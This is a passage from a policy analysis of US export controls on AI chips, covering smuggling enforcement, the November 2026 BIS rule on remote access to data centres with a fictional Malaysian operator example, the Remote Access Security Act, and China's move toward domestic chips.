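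Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in 2020 that the international anti-money-laundering system recovers less than 0.1 percent of criminal money, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered. His figure leaves out crimes that people abandoned and criminals whom police caught with the help of bank records, so it is a poor measure of deterrence. Even so, the returns look low relative to the cost.

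Heavier penalties can also lead to too many reports. The economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011 that a bank facing large fines for missing a suspicious transaction will report almost everything, which buries the useful reports among useless ones. Chip sellers could easily over-report in the same way when applying BIS's broader warning signs. A high threshold, such as the one Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers, would keep the number of reports small.

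The comparison with banking is imperfect, mostly because chips are easier to track than money. A launderer can split money into thousands of payments and move it through five countries in a day, whereas a server weighs over 100 kilograms, has a serial number and needs a building with a large electricity supply. There are also far fewer large buyers of AI chips than bank customers. An inspector can visit a data centre to check whether the chips are still there, but a bank examiner can't do the same for cash that has left an account. The evidence on identity checks alone still applies fairly directly, because a shell company looks the same on paper whether it is opening an account or ordering servers.

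### Futile or underfunded

One argument against a stricter KYC rule is that it would do little to stop smuggling and would mainly add paperwork for honest buyers, because smuggling is so profitable that someone will replace each broker who goes to prison. Singapore's police allege that about S$38 million in criminal proceeds went into Wei's house alone, and a new company costs almost nothing to register. The alleged smugglers in these cases got past sellers and banks that already had compliance departments, and more than a gigawatt of chips may have reached China despite four years of controls.

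The scale of smuggling is hard to judge without an estimate of what China would have bought legally. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China could soon be a $50 billion market for the company. He had an obvious interest in a high number, but if he was roughly right, the $11 billion in the 2026 trade figures is about a fifth of that market. Even if the true amount were twice as large, the controls would still be keeping out more than half of what Chinese companies wanted and making them pay smugglers' prices for the rest.

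Enforcers also have not tried some cheap measures. One officer can't cover South-East Asia, and hiring a few dozen more would cost less than one large shipment of servers. No supplier has paid a penalty in these AI-chip cases, although BIS fined Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. Fining a chip seller that ignored obvious signs of smuggling might make other sellers more careful, as the Bank of Boston's penalty did in banking.

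The record supports the second reading better, but mostly for inspection. Spending more to collect company documents would probably achieve little, since these buyers already had documents. A larger budget wouldn't solve everything either, because the two-year delay in listing Megaspeed seems to have come more from trade diplomacy than from a staff shortage. Inspectors also can't stop a Chinese company from renting chips lawfully.

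*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, models what would happen if the United States stopped smuggling, enforced limits on remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. In 2027 the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. If the American total is the same in both cases, smuggling, remote access and the H200 licences together supply about half of the compute that Chinese companies would have without these measures. The model does not separate the effect of smuggling from that of the other two.

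The advantage might not last. In the same scenario, the ratio rises to 17 by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly but falls to 5 if it grows quickly. Rhodium Group therefore treats China's own chip production as the main uncertainty by the end of the decade, even if American enforcement works.

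## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 BIS brought most large rentals of this kind into the licensing system. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, which in practice mostly means Chinese companies. The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are.

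BIS issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the text in response. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" throughout because of an executive order.

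### The threshold in chips

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, manages about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so fewer than half as many are enough:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Forty-two B200 servers, with eight chips each, are enough to cross the threshold. The H100 figure still matters because older chips are still widely used. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H100's generation.

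The threshold is low for training. In 100 days, 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations specified in the 2023 executive order on AI. But BIS says it wants to prevent advanced models from being run as well as trained, and 760 H100s can serve a finished model to many users.

The threshold also measures capacity, whereas Egan and Heim proposed counting total operations. A Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets more computing done than one that rents 7,000 for a month, yet only the second is over the limit. The advantage of measuring capacity is that an inspector can count chips but can't count operations that finished last year.

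BIS is less clear about whether chips rented to different customers count towards the same total. Its summary refers to compute for "companies" from the listed countries, but its explanation of the licence requirement refers to "an entity". A data centre that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies is over the threshold on the first reading and under it on the second, so a cautious operator would add them together.

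According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A customer therefore can't avoid the threshold by renting 500 chips at each of three sites that the operator runs as one. Splitting the work among unconnected operators still seems possible, which is a poor way to train one large model but works well for running many copies of a finished one.

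### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

The known contracts are far above the threshold. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have used Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity in contracts lasting five to seven years. The contracts and the training were all lawful at the time.

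Nobody knows how much US compute China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post on The Substrate, puts the likely figure at around 670,000 H100-equivalents (chips of all kinds, converted by computing power) if press reports are accurate. It also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that produced an estimate of about 1 million. Some of the reported deals are for data centres still under construction, so the amount in use when the rule arrived may have been lower.

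The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calculates in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's access to advanced compute by about 60 percent. This implies that Chinese companies had about 1.1 million from other sources. If BIS refused every licence and nobody evaded the rule, they would lose somewhat more than a third of their compute. At 1.25 kilowatts each, the rented chips would draw about 840 megawatts, a little over half of the 1.5 gigawatts of chips that SemiAnalysis believes smugglers have brought into China. Large rentals should be easier to stop than smuggling, because companies such as Tencent have signed contracts for them in their own names.

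### Why the rule follows the chip

BIS could not simply ban the rentals. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the 2018 act covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, and that BIS had said since 2009 that rented computing time is not an item. So the rule controls the supply of the chip, and whether that supply needs a licence depends partly on who the data centre's customers are. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says this narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

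A company could try to avoid such a rule by buying chips for local customers and renting them to a Chinese developer a month later. BIS addresses this by regulating in-country transfers, which in export law include a change in what an item is used for. If a data centre starts providing compute above the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies to people who had no part in the original sale.

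The rule also drops the usual minimum share of American content for controlling foreign-made products. A controlled chip of American origin remains controlled inside a foreign server, even if it accounts for little of the server's value.

Services that began before 19 November are harder to treat as transfers, because neither the chip nor its use has changed. BIS gives their operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat to cut off their supply of new chips may reflect doubt about whether BIS can punish a lawful service for continuing. It is still a serious threat to an operator that needs to replace its hardware every few years.

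Another gap is that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

### What BIS still allows

BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so renting chips will be slightly easier than owning them. A Beijing company could ask to rent H200s from a Malaysian operator and have some prospect of approval, while an application to ship them to its Malaysian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial.

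This part of the rule requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption preserves a good deal of ordinary business for companies like ByteDance and Alibaba. But these companies also train large language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. So an operator has to find out what its customer is running, which Egan and Heim found to be the hardest part of a customer check.

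### Five countries that need a licence for everyone

The destination alone is enough to require a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A supplier now needs a licence to serve a hospital in Kuala Lumpur, even if the hospital has no Chinese connections. By contrast, small orders would not have counted towards a country's cap under the abandoned Diffusion Rule.

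Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese customers. An American cloud company can bring chips into Johor without a licence, but it needs one before renting a thousand H100s there to Tencent.

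The exemption gives American cloud companies a large advantage over local ones, which may wait months for chips that their American rivals can import at once. BIS can act against an American parent company more easily if something goes wrong. Still, the location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to its honesty, and several of the alleged smugglers worked through companies in Texas, New York and California.

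BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system among the possible consequences. Malaysia showed little wish to risk these consequences. Four days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said the country was considering a law to let the government monitor how data centres use high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on 18 November he said operators should comply with the American restrictions.

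### Customer checks as a condition of supply

Under BIS's older guidance, a seller who saw no red flag could generally rely on what the customer said. Under the new rule, BIS demands "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters. They have to find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls any part of a customer, even through other companies.

The checks run down the supply chain. A server maker has to ask the data centre who will use the chips, and the data centre has to ask each customer who owns it. If a customer sublets its chips, someone has to ask about the subtenants as well, because the rule covers indirect access. If the data centre can't answer, its supplier has a good reason to hold back the order.

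This makes the customer check a condition of getting chips, much as the Diffusion Rule would have done for the largest operators. But Commerce will learn about Chinese customers mainly from operators that apply for licences, whereas the 2024 cloud proposal would have required American providers to report every large training run by a foreign customer.

BIS's wording on ownership is broader than the banking standard, which does not count passive investors with less than 25 percent. The data centre is supposed to know about a Chinese investor who owns 10 percent of a Singapore developer, even though his stake would not trigger the licence requirement, which depends on the developer's headquarters and ultimate parent. Tracing every small shareholder of every large customer would be a lot of work.

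Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless the designer shows otherwise by one of several approved routes. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule restricts the use of those routes, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. A Chinese company should therefore find it harder to order AI chips from TSMC through a design firm in Singapore.

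### A data centre operator in Johor

Teluk Compute, a fictional company headquartered in Johor Bahru, owns 4,000 H100s in two data centres, one in Johor and one near Kuala Lumpur. A private network lets it run both data centres as a single system. A video app company with a parent in Beijing rents 900 of the chips to choose which clips to show its users. Orchard Models, a Singapore developer, rents another 900 to train language models, with 500 in Johor and 400 near Kuala Lumpur. The other customers are Malaysian.

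Teluk has always filed Orchard as Singaporean. In late November it asks for an ownership chart and learns that Orchard belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a company in Hangzhou. (Had Orchard refused to answer, Teluk could hardly have claimed ignorance afterwards.) It then counts the chips:

Johor: 500 × 15,800 = 7,900,000

Kuala Lumpur: 400 × 15,800 = 6,320,000

Each site is below the threshold, but the sites are linked and their total is 14,220,000. Teluk needs a licence by 17 February to carry on as before. American officials have up to 90 days to decide an application, and longer if they pause the count to ask questions, so if Teluk applies on 1 December it may not get a decision until March.

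Teluk could drop Orchard, but at $2 per chip-hour it would lose $15.8 million a year. It could cut the connection between its sites, but that would make both less useful to everyone. The cheapest option is to reduce Orchard to 750 chips, or 11,850,000 TPP, which would cost Teluk $2.6 million a year. Orchard would keep five-sixths of its compute, and the US government would not learn of the arrangement. Tencent could not do the same with its 15,000 B200s in Japan, because it would have to give up about 98 percent of them.

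The video app needs no licence as long as it only recommends clips. In the spring, the company behind it asks to train a chatbot on its 900 chips overnight, when fewer people are watching. Teluk now has to apply for a licence or refuse the request. A less careful customer would have started without asking, and Teluk might have noticed only if it was monitoring how the chips were being used.

Meanwhile Teluk orders 800 B200s for a group of Malaysian hospitals. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia and Teluk is not American. Before applying, the supplier asks Teluk for a list of its customers and finds Orchard and the video app on it. Neither arrangement breaks the rule, but the supplier may decide that another buyer is less trouble.

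Suppose the chips arrive, and two years later the hospitals leave. A Shenzhen robotics company offers to rent 400 of the B200s, which total 14,400,000 TPP. Teluk must get a licence before the new customer logs in, even though Teluk is not buying or shipping any chips.

Real arrangements can have more layers than this. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. The rule puts the duty on the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer, so none of these parties could safely assume that the others had checked.

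### Who wrote the rule, and the dispute over past deployments

BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was finishing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics.

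Agencies do not usually disown their regulations. The statement is consistent with the Treasury Secretary's complaint that Commerce had held up the Megaspeed listing, and Commerce may have been telling Beijing, or the chip industry, whom to blame. BIS will handle the licence applications, and "case by case" review gives it wide discretion. If it is reluctant about the rule, it could approve applications generously.

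Lawyers have objected most sharply to what the rule says about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls a series of these assertions "contestable". If such deployments were illegal all along, operators could face penalties for contracts they signed years ago on their lawyers' advice.

The operators have a good case. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before the rule, and Freshfields said much the same in July 2026. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they did not have to stop using chips they already had if they otherwise followed the regulations. Holland & Knight noted that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator.

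Their case is weaker where one Chinese customer used all the chips. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, a supplier has needed a licence since November 2023 for chips that it knows are "destined for" a company headquartered in China. If a Malaysian data centre bought chips solely to fulfil a five-year contract with a Chinese developer, officials could argue that the chips were destined for the developer from the start. That argument would be hard to make against an ordinary cloud company that rents the same chips to one customer after another.

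Morrison Foerster also expects companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would make compliance easier to prove, but the operator would lose some of the efficiency of running everything as one system.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress would let BIS regulate the rental itself. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, after a 2024 version stalled in the Senate. The bill would add remote access to the activities BIS may control under the 2018 act. BIS could then regulate remote access to chips in American data centres, and to chips already abroad whose use has not changed. Companies would also find it much harder to argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers.

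The bill would restrict nobody by itself because, as Freshfields points out, it leaves BIS to decide which items, countries and uses to control. The firm describes remote access under the bill as a foreign person using an item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The bill requires at least negligence, a lower bar than the knowledge that most of BIS's end-use rules require.

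The Senate text, S. 3519, is narrower. According to IAPS, it covers only governments, companies and people connected with China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its definition of cloud infrastructure also includes only infrastructure as a service. A Chinese developer could therefore use the same chips to train the same model but avoid the bill by using a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training tools as well as the machines. IAPS recommends adding such platforms to the definition, which seems an easy improvement.

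The House text appears to go further and cover software as a service, meaning finished programs, such as chatbots, that people use over a network. BIS could therefore decide which foreigners may use American AI models. Commerce has already tried something similar. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic, the American AI company, a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on rules about military intelligence. It was unclear whether these applied to people who only used a model online, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS thinks Congress should set explicit limits on this power if it wants BIS to have it.

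The Senate had not voted on the bill by 30 July 2026, when Freshfields suggested that it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among forthcoming measures. Four days later, House Republicans released a defence bill that, according to Chris McGuire, would make Commerce require licences for remote access. That would be stronger than the original act, which lets BIS decide whether to require them.

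### Early effects on data-centre business

Investors in Malaysia reacted within a day. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which cites The Edge Malaysia. That was the low point of one day's trading, in the week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, so it is only rough evidence of what the rule itself will cost.

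Malaysia has a lot at stake. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 percent, of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left. Projects that depend on Chinese customers may struggle to find funding. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also describes these projects as the most exposed, but notes that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

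A Shanghai-based source who once managed a Malaysian data-centre project was much gloomier. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that operators in South-East Asia have signed for may never be built. He said some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, and had set aside half of it for Chinese clients. This is one anonymous person's view, and it mostly concerns data centres that do not exist yet. The effect on existing ones should be smaller. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, and the 840 megawatts or so that Chinese companies may be renting worldwide would be less than 4 percent of that.

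Suppliers have also become cautious. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. They also mention reports that Dell and Supermicro cannot deliver servers that buyers in the region had already ordered, and that banks have put loans on hold. Much of this may simply be compliance, because the licence requirement took effect at once, with only a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already in transit. Most non-American buyers in those countries therefore have to wait, even if they have no Chinese customers.

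Some operators that had signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The rule limits whom they can sell to, because the licence requirement also covers transfers within the five countries. American companies are the easiest lawful buyers and could get the chips cheaply, but a smuggler might well offer more.

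## China's move from American chips to its own

A Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips in Johor can apply for licensed H200s, buy from smugglers or switch to Chinese chips. China's government has been trying to make Chinese chips a practical option since 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips as a class, so American controls can't have caused the policy of self-reliance. They may still have sped it up, mainly by giving Chinese chip makers customers who used to prefer Nvidia.

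### Chinese funds and American controls

In June 2014 China's cabinet issued guidelines for building a national chip industry. That September the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan (roughly $20 billion). Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy published in 2015, set a goal of making 70 percent of core components and materials in China by 2025.

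American pressure also began before 2022. In 2018 the Commerce Department cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts for about three months, which nearly put it out of business. The department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. The Big Fund's second round, of about 204 billion yuan, came five months after Huawei was added to the list. So only the plans of 2014 and 2015 are good evidence of what China wanted before that pressure.

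The October 2022 controls went much further. According to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, they barred sales of AI chips above a threshold, limited Chinese designers' access to foreign chip factories, and restricted exports of chip-making equipment, components and design software. Japan announced its own equipment restrictions in May 2023, and the Netherlands did so in June. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023 and extended them in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

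China started the Big Fund's third round in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. The size suggests that the controls made domestic chips more important to Beijing, although the government had been adding money every five years anyway.

### Beijing's limits on buying from Nvidia

Nvidia responded to the controls by designing weaker chips for China. The H20, on sale from 2024, has only about 15 percent of an H100's TPP, but its memory makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration decided to allow sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China.

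Security experts and former officials called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Howard Lutnick, as Phenomenal World (2025) reports. Lutnick had defended the reversal on television by saying Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. According to the *Financial Times*, senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, and regulators began discouraging companies from buying the chip.

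China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In September the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

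The H200, which Trump cleared for sale that December, got a more mixed reception. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, mostly for large internet companies. In October, China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) said that Chinese companies still needed approval to import the Nvidia chips that American rules allow.

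Both governments therefore restrict sales of the same chip to the same buyers. Beijing's policy looks more like rationing than a ban, since it lets in some H200s for companies that badly need them while keeping other customers for Huawei. The shift to Chinese chips is hard to blame entirely on Washington, which twice offered chips that Beijing then discouraged or held back. But Beijing made those choices after three years of American controls and a sudden ban on the H20, which would have made any government wary of relying on American supplies.

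### Market share and computing power

The market-research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86 percent. Nvidia had 34 percent of the market and Huawei had 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company once held 95 percent.

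IDC's figures imply that Chinese companies had between 48 and 64 percent of the market. IDC counts graphics processors, such as Nvidia's, separately from chips designed only for AI, such as Huawei's Ascend line. Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin made about 965,000 of the AI-only chips, or 95 percent. Other companies, some of them Chinese, shipped about 313,000 graphics processors, and the exact Chinese share depends on how many of these the Chinese companies made. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports a share above 50 percent, which is consistent with this range.

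Forecasts give Chinese chips a larger share. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects those two companies to dominate, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market. Eric Xu of Huawei said in the autumn that Ascend had already overtaken Nvidia in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*). IDC's figures for the first half of the year don't show this, but Xu may have used later data or counted sales differently.

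Output grew along with Huawei's share, which could have risen just because Nvidia sold fewer chips. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while shipments of AI-only chips rose by about 450,000. Many of the lost Nvidia chips were probably H20s, which have much less computing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so China may have gained computing power from the switch.

China is much further behind in total computing power, which ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* treats as the measure that matters most, because a country can make up for weaker chips to some extent by using more of them. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, an article on a small trade site, gives the 910C 60 to 70 percent of an H100's performance in running language models. Hart also puts it at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300 on 4-bit numbers, the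 format that most flatters the B300. If Huawei kept up its first-half pace all year and every chip were a 910C, its output would be

572,000 × 2 ÷ 7 ≈ 163,000 B300-equivalents

David Feith, in a paper published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives a range of 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei in 2026, against about 6.89 million on the American side. So even the top of his range is only 2.3 percent of the American figure. Measuring in 16-bit numbers, which developers still use widely for training, is kinder to Huawei:

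572,000 × 2 × 0.65 ≈ 744,000 H100-equivalents

On those numbers, a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 323,000 B300s, still under 5 percent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei can therefore win the Chinese market even as its output falls further behind Nvidia's worldwide output.

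Chinese chips also seem to do better at running models than at training the largest ones, where Li says Nvidia still dominates. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. One failed chip among thousands can stop a training run, whereas a company that answers chatbot queries can send them to another machine.

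### Tools and memory

A chip factory prints circuits with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The Netherlands has never licensed the export of one to China. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, uses older machines that print with 193-nanometre light, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Every extra pass takes time and can add defects that ruin the chip.

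Suppose a silicon wafer has room for 80 of Huawei's processors and 40 percent of them work, the yield the *Financial Times* reported for Huawei in early 2025. Each 910C chip contains two processors, so the 32 that work are enough for 16 chips. At a yield of 80 percent, the same wafer would provide enough for 32 chips, with no additional machines. Engineers at SMIC can raise the yield through practice, which is one way that more orders lead to better production.

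Huawei also used processors made in Taiwan. TSMC made them for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and they were found in Huawei's products in 2024. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them, enough for about a million 910Cs. Some chips counted as Chinese output therefore came from a Taiwanese manufacturer that had not established who its real customer was. The stricter checks on foundries in the November 2026 rule target this kind of purchase and probably slow Huawei more than checks on people who rent chips.

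High-bandwidth memory is the other bottleneck. A processor running a large model spends much of its time waiting for data, and ordinary memory can't deliver it fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Huawei stocked up before the 2024 ban and has begun using its own version. But ChangXin, the main Chinese memory maker, is "still years behind", according to an analyst quoted in AMAC's *Is China Falling Behind in the Chip Wars*.

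China is spending heavily to remove these limits. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took most of two decades to get from a prototype to a machine that could run day and night in a factory.

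### Three studies of supply shocks

In a 2024 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors studied how US restrictions on sales to Chinese companies affected those companies' American suppliers. They matched the export-control lists with commercial supply-chain data and compared affected suppliers with similar companies. After a customer was listed, the average supplier's shares fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and $130 billion in total. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the government had not restricted.

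This last result matters for customer checks because it shows sellers withdrawing from lawful business with China when the rules make it risky. Lawfare, citing the Federal Reserve research, puts the loss at more than $150 billion and reports that Chinese companies filled the gaps with suppliers outside the United States, some of them in China. The study is good evidence that controls redirect orders, but weaker evidence about self-reliance, since a company that replaces an American part with a Japanese one still depends on foreigners, and share prices measure investors' expectations.

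Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei (2024) used American and Chinese patents from the first two decades of this century to measure how far each country's inventors built on the other's work. In fields where inventors came to build less on the other country's work, Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower productivity and stock-market value. One explanation is that they spent their research budgets reinventing things they could previously buy. But the finding is a correlation across fields, most of which had nothing to do with export controls, and Chinese subsidies reward companies for filing patents whether or not the inventions are useful.

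Neither study isolates the effect of the 2022 controls. Réka Juhász (2018) used a cleaner design to study a much older case, the Napoleonic Wars, which kept British cotton yarn out of northern France more effectively than out of the south. Mechanised spinning grew faster in the better-protected regions, and they kept their lead for decades after peace returned. So an interruption to trade can build a lasting industry. However, French spinners could get the machines they needed despite a British export ban, while China's chip makers have had protection without full access to the machines they need.

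### How much the controls sped things up

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips China would have made without them. The government would still have funded factories, and Huawei would still have designed its Ascend chips, which it announced in 2018. But Alibaba and Tencent would probably have kept buying Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with software their engineers already knew.

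China made a similar move on a smaller scale in supercomputing. In 2015 the United States refused Intel a licence to supply processors for upgrading Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. A year later China unveiled a faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, built with its own processors. Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway line since the 2000s, and its processors never became a serious commercial rival to Intel's, though critics of controls often cite the case. The refusal probably moved some money and prestige towards an existing project.

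China's lag in chip manufacturing changed little in the decade to 2024. "Ten years ago, [Chinese companies] were two generations behind," said the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson, quoted in ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024). He said the gap was the same five years later and again in 2024. This doesn't settle whether the controls worked or backfired, since China neither caught up nor fell further behind. Two effects of the controls may have roughly cancelled out. Barring Nvidia's best chips sent customers to Chinese chip makers, while barring the best manufacturing tools limited what those companies could produce.

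The bigger limit on China's move to its own chips seems to have shifted from demand to supply. Until about 2022, Chinese chips were available, but few large companies wanted them. By 2026, Chinese companies wanted more than Huawei and its rivals could make. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint. Money is also scarce. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

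If Chinese factories already sell everything they make, shutting out more Nvidia chips won't quickly raise their output. Replacing the roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may have been renting abroad would take about 11 months of Huawei's production, by the calculation above, and other customers are already waiting for those chips. So in the short run, the remote-access rule mostly reduces the compute that Chinese companies have.

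Demand still matters over a longer period. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a protected home market as one of China's two structural advantages, along with its production capacity, because steady sales allow companies to cut costs and pay for research and bigger factories. Huawei can use its current profits to improve its future yields. Biren, a much smaller Chinese chip company, earned revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, about 20 times the figure from a year earlier, according to Hart. Its backers now have a reason to finance another generation of chips, and they might not have had one if Biren's customers could freely buy from Nvidia.

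### Huang's case for selling

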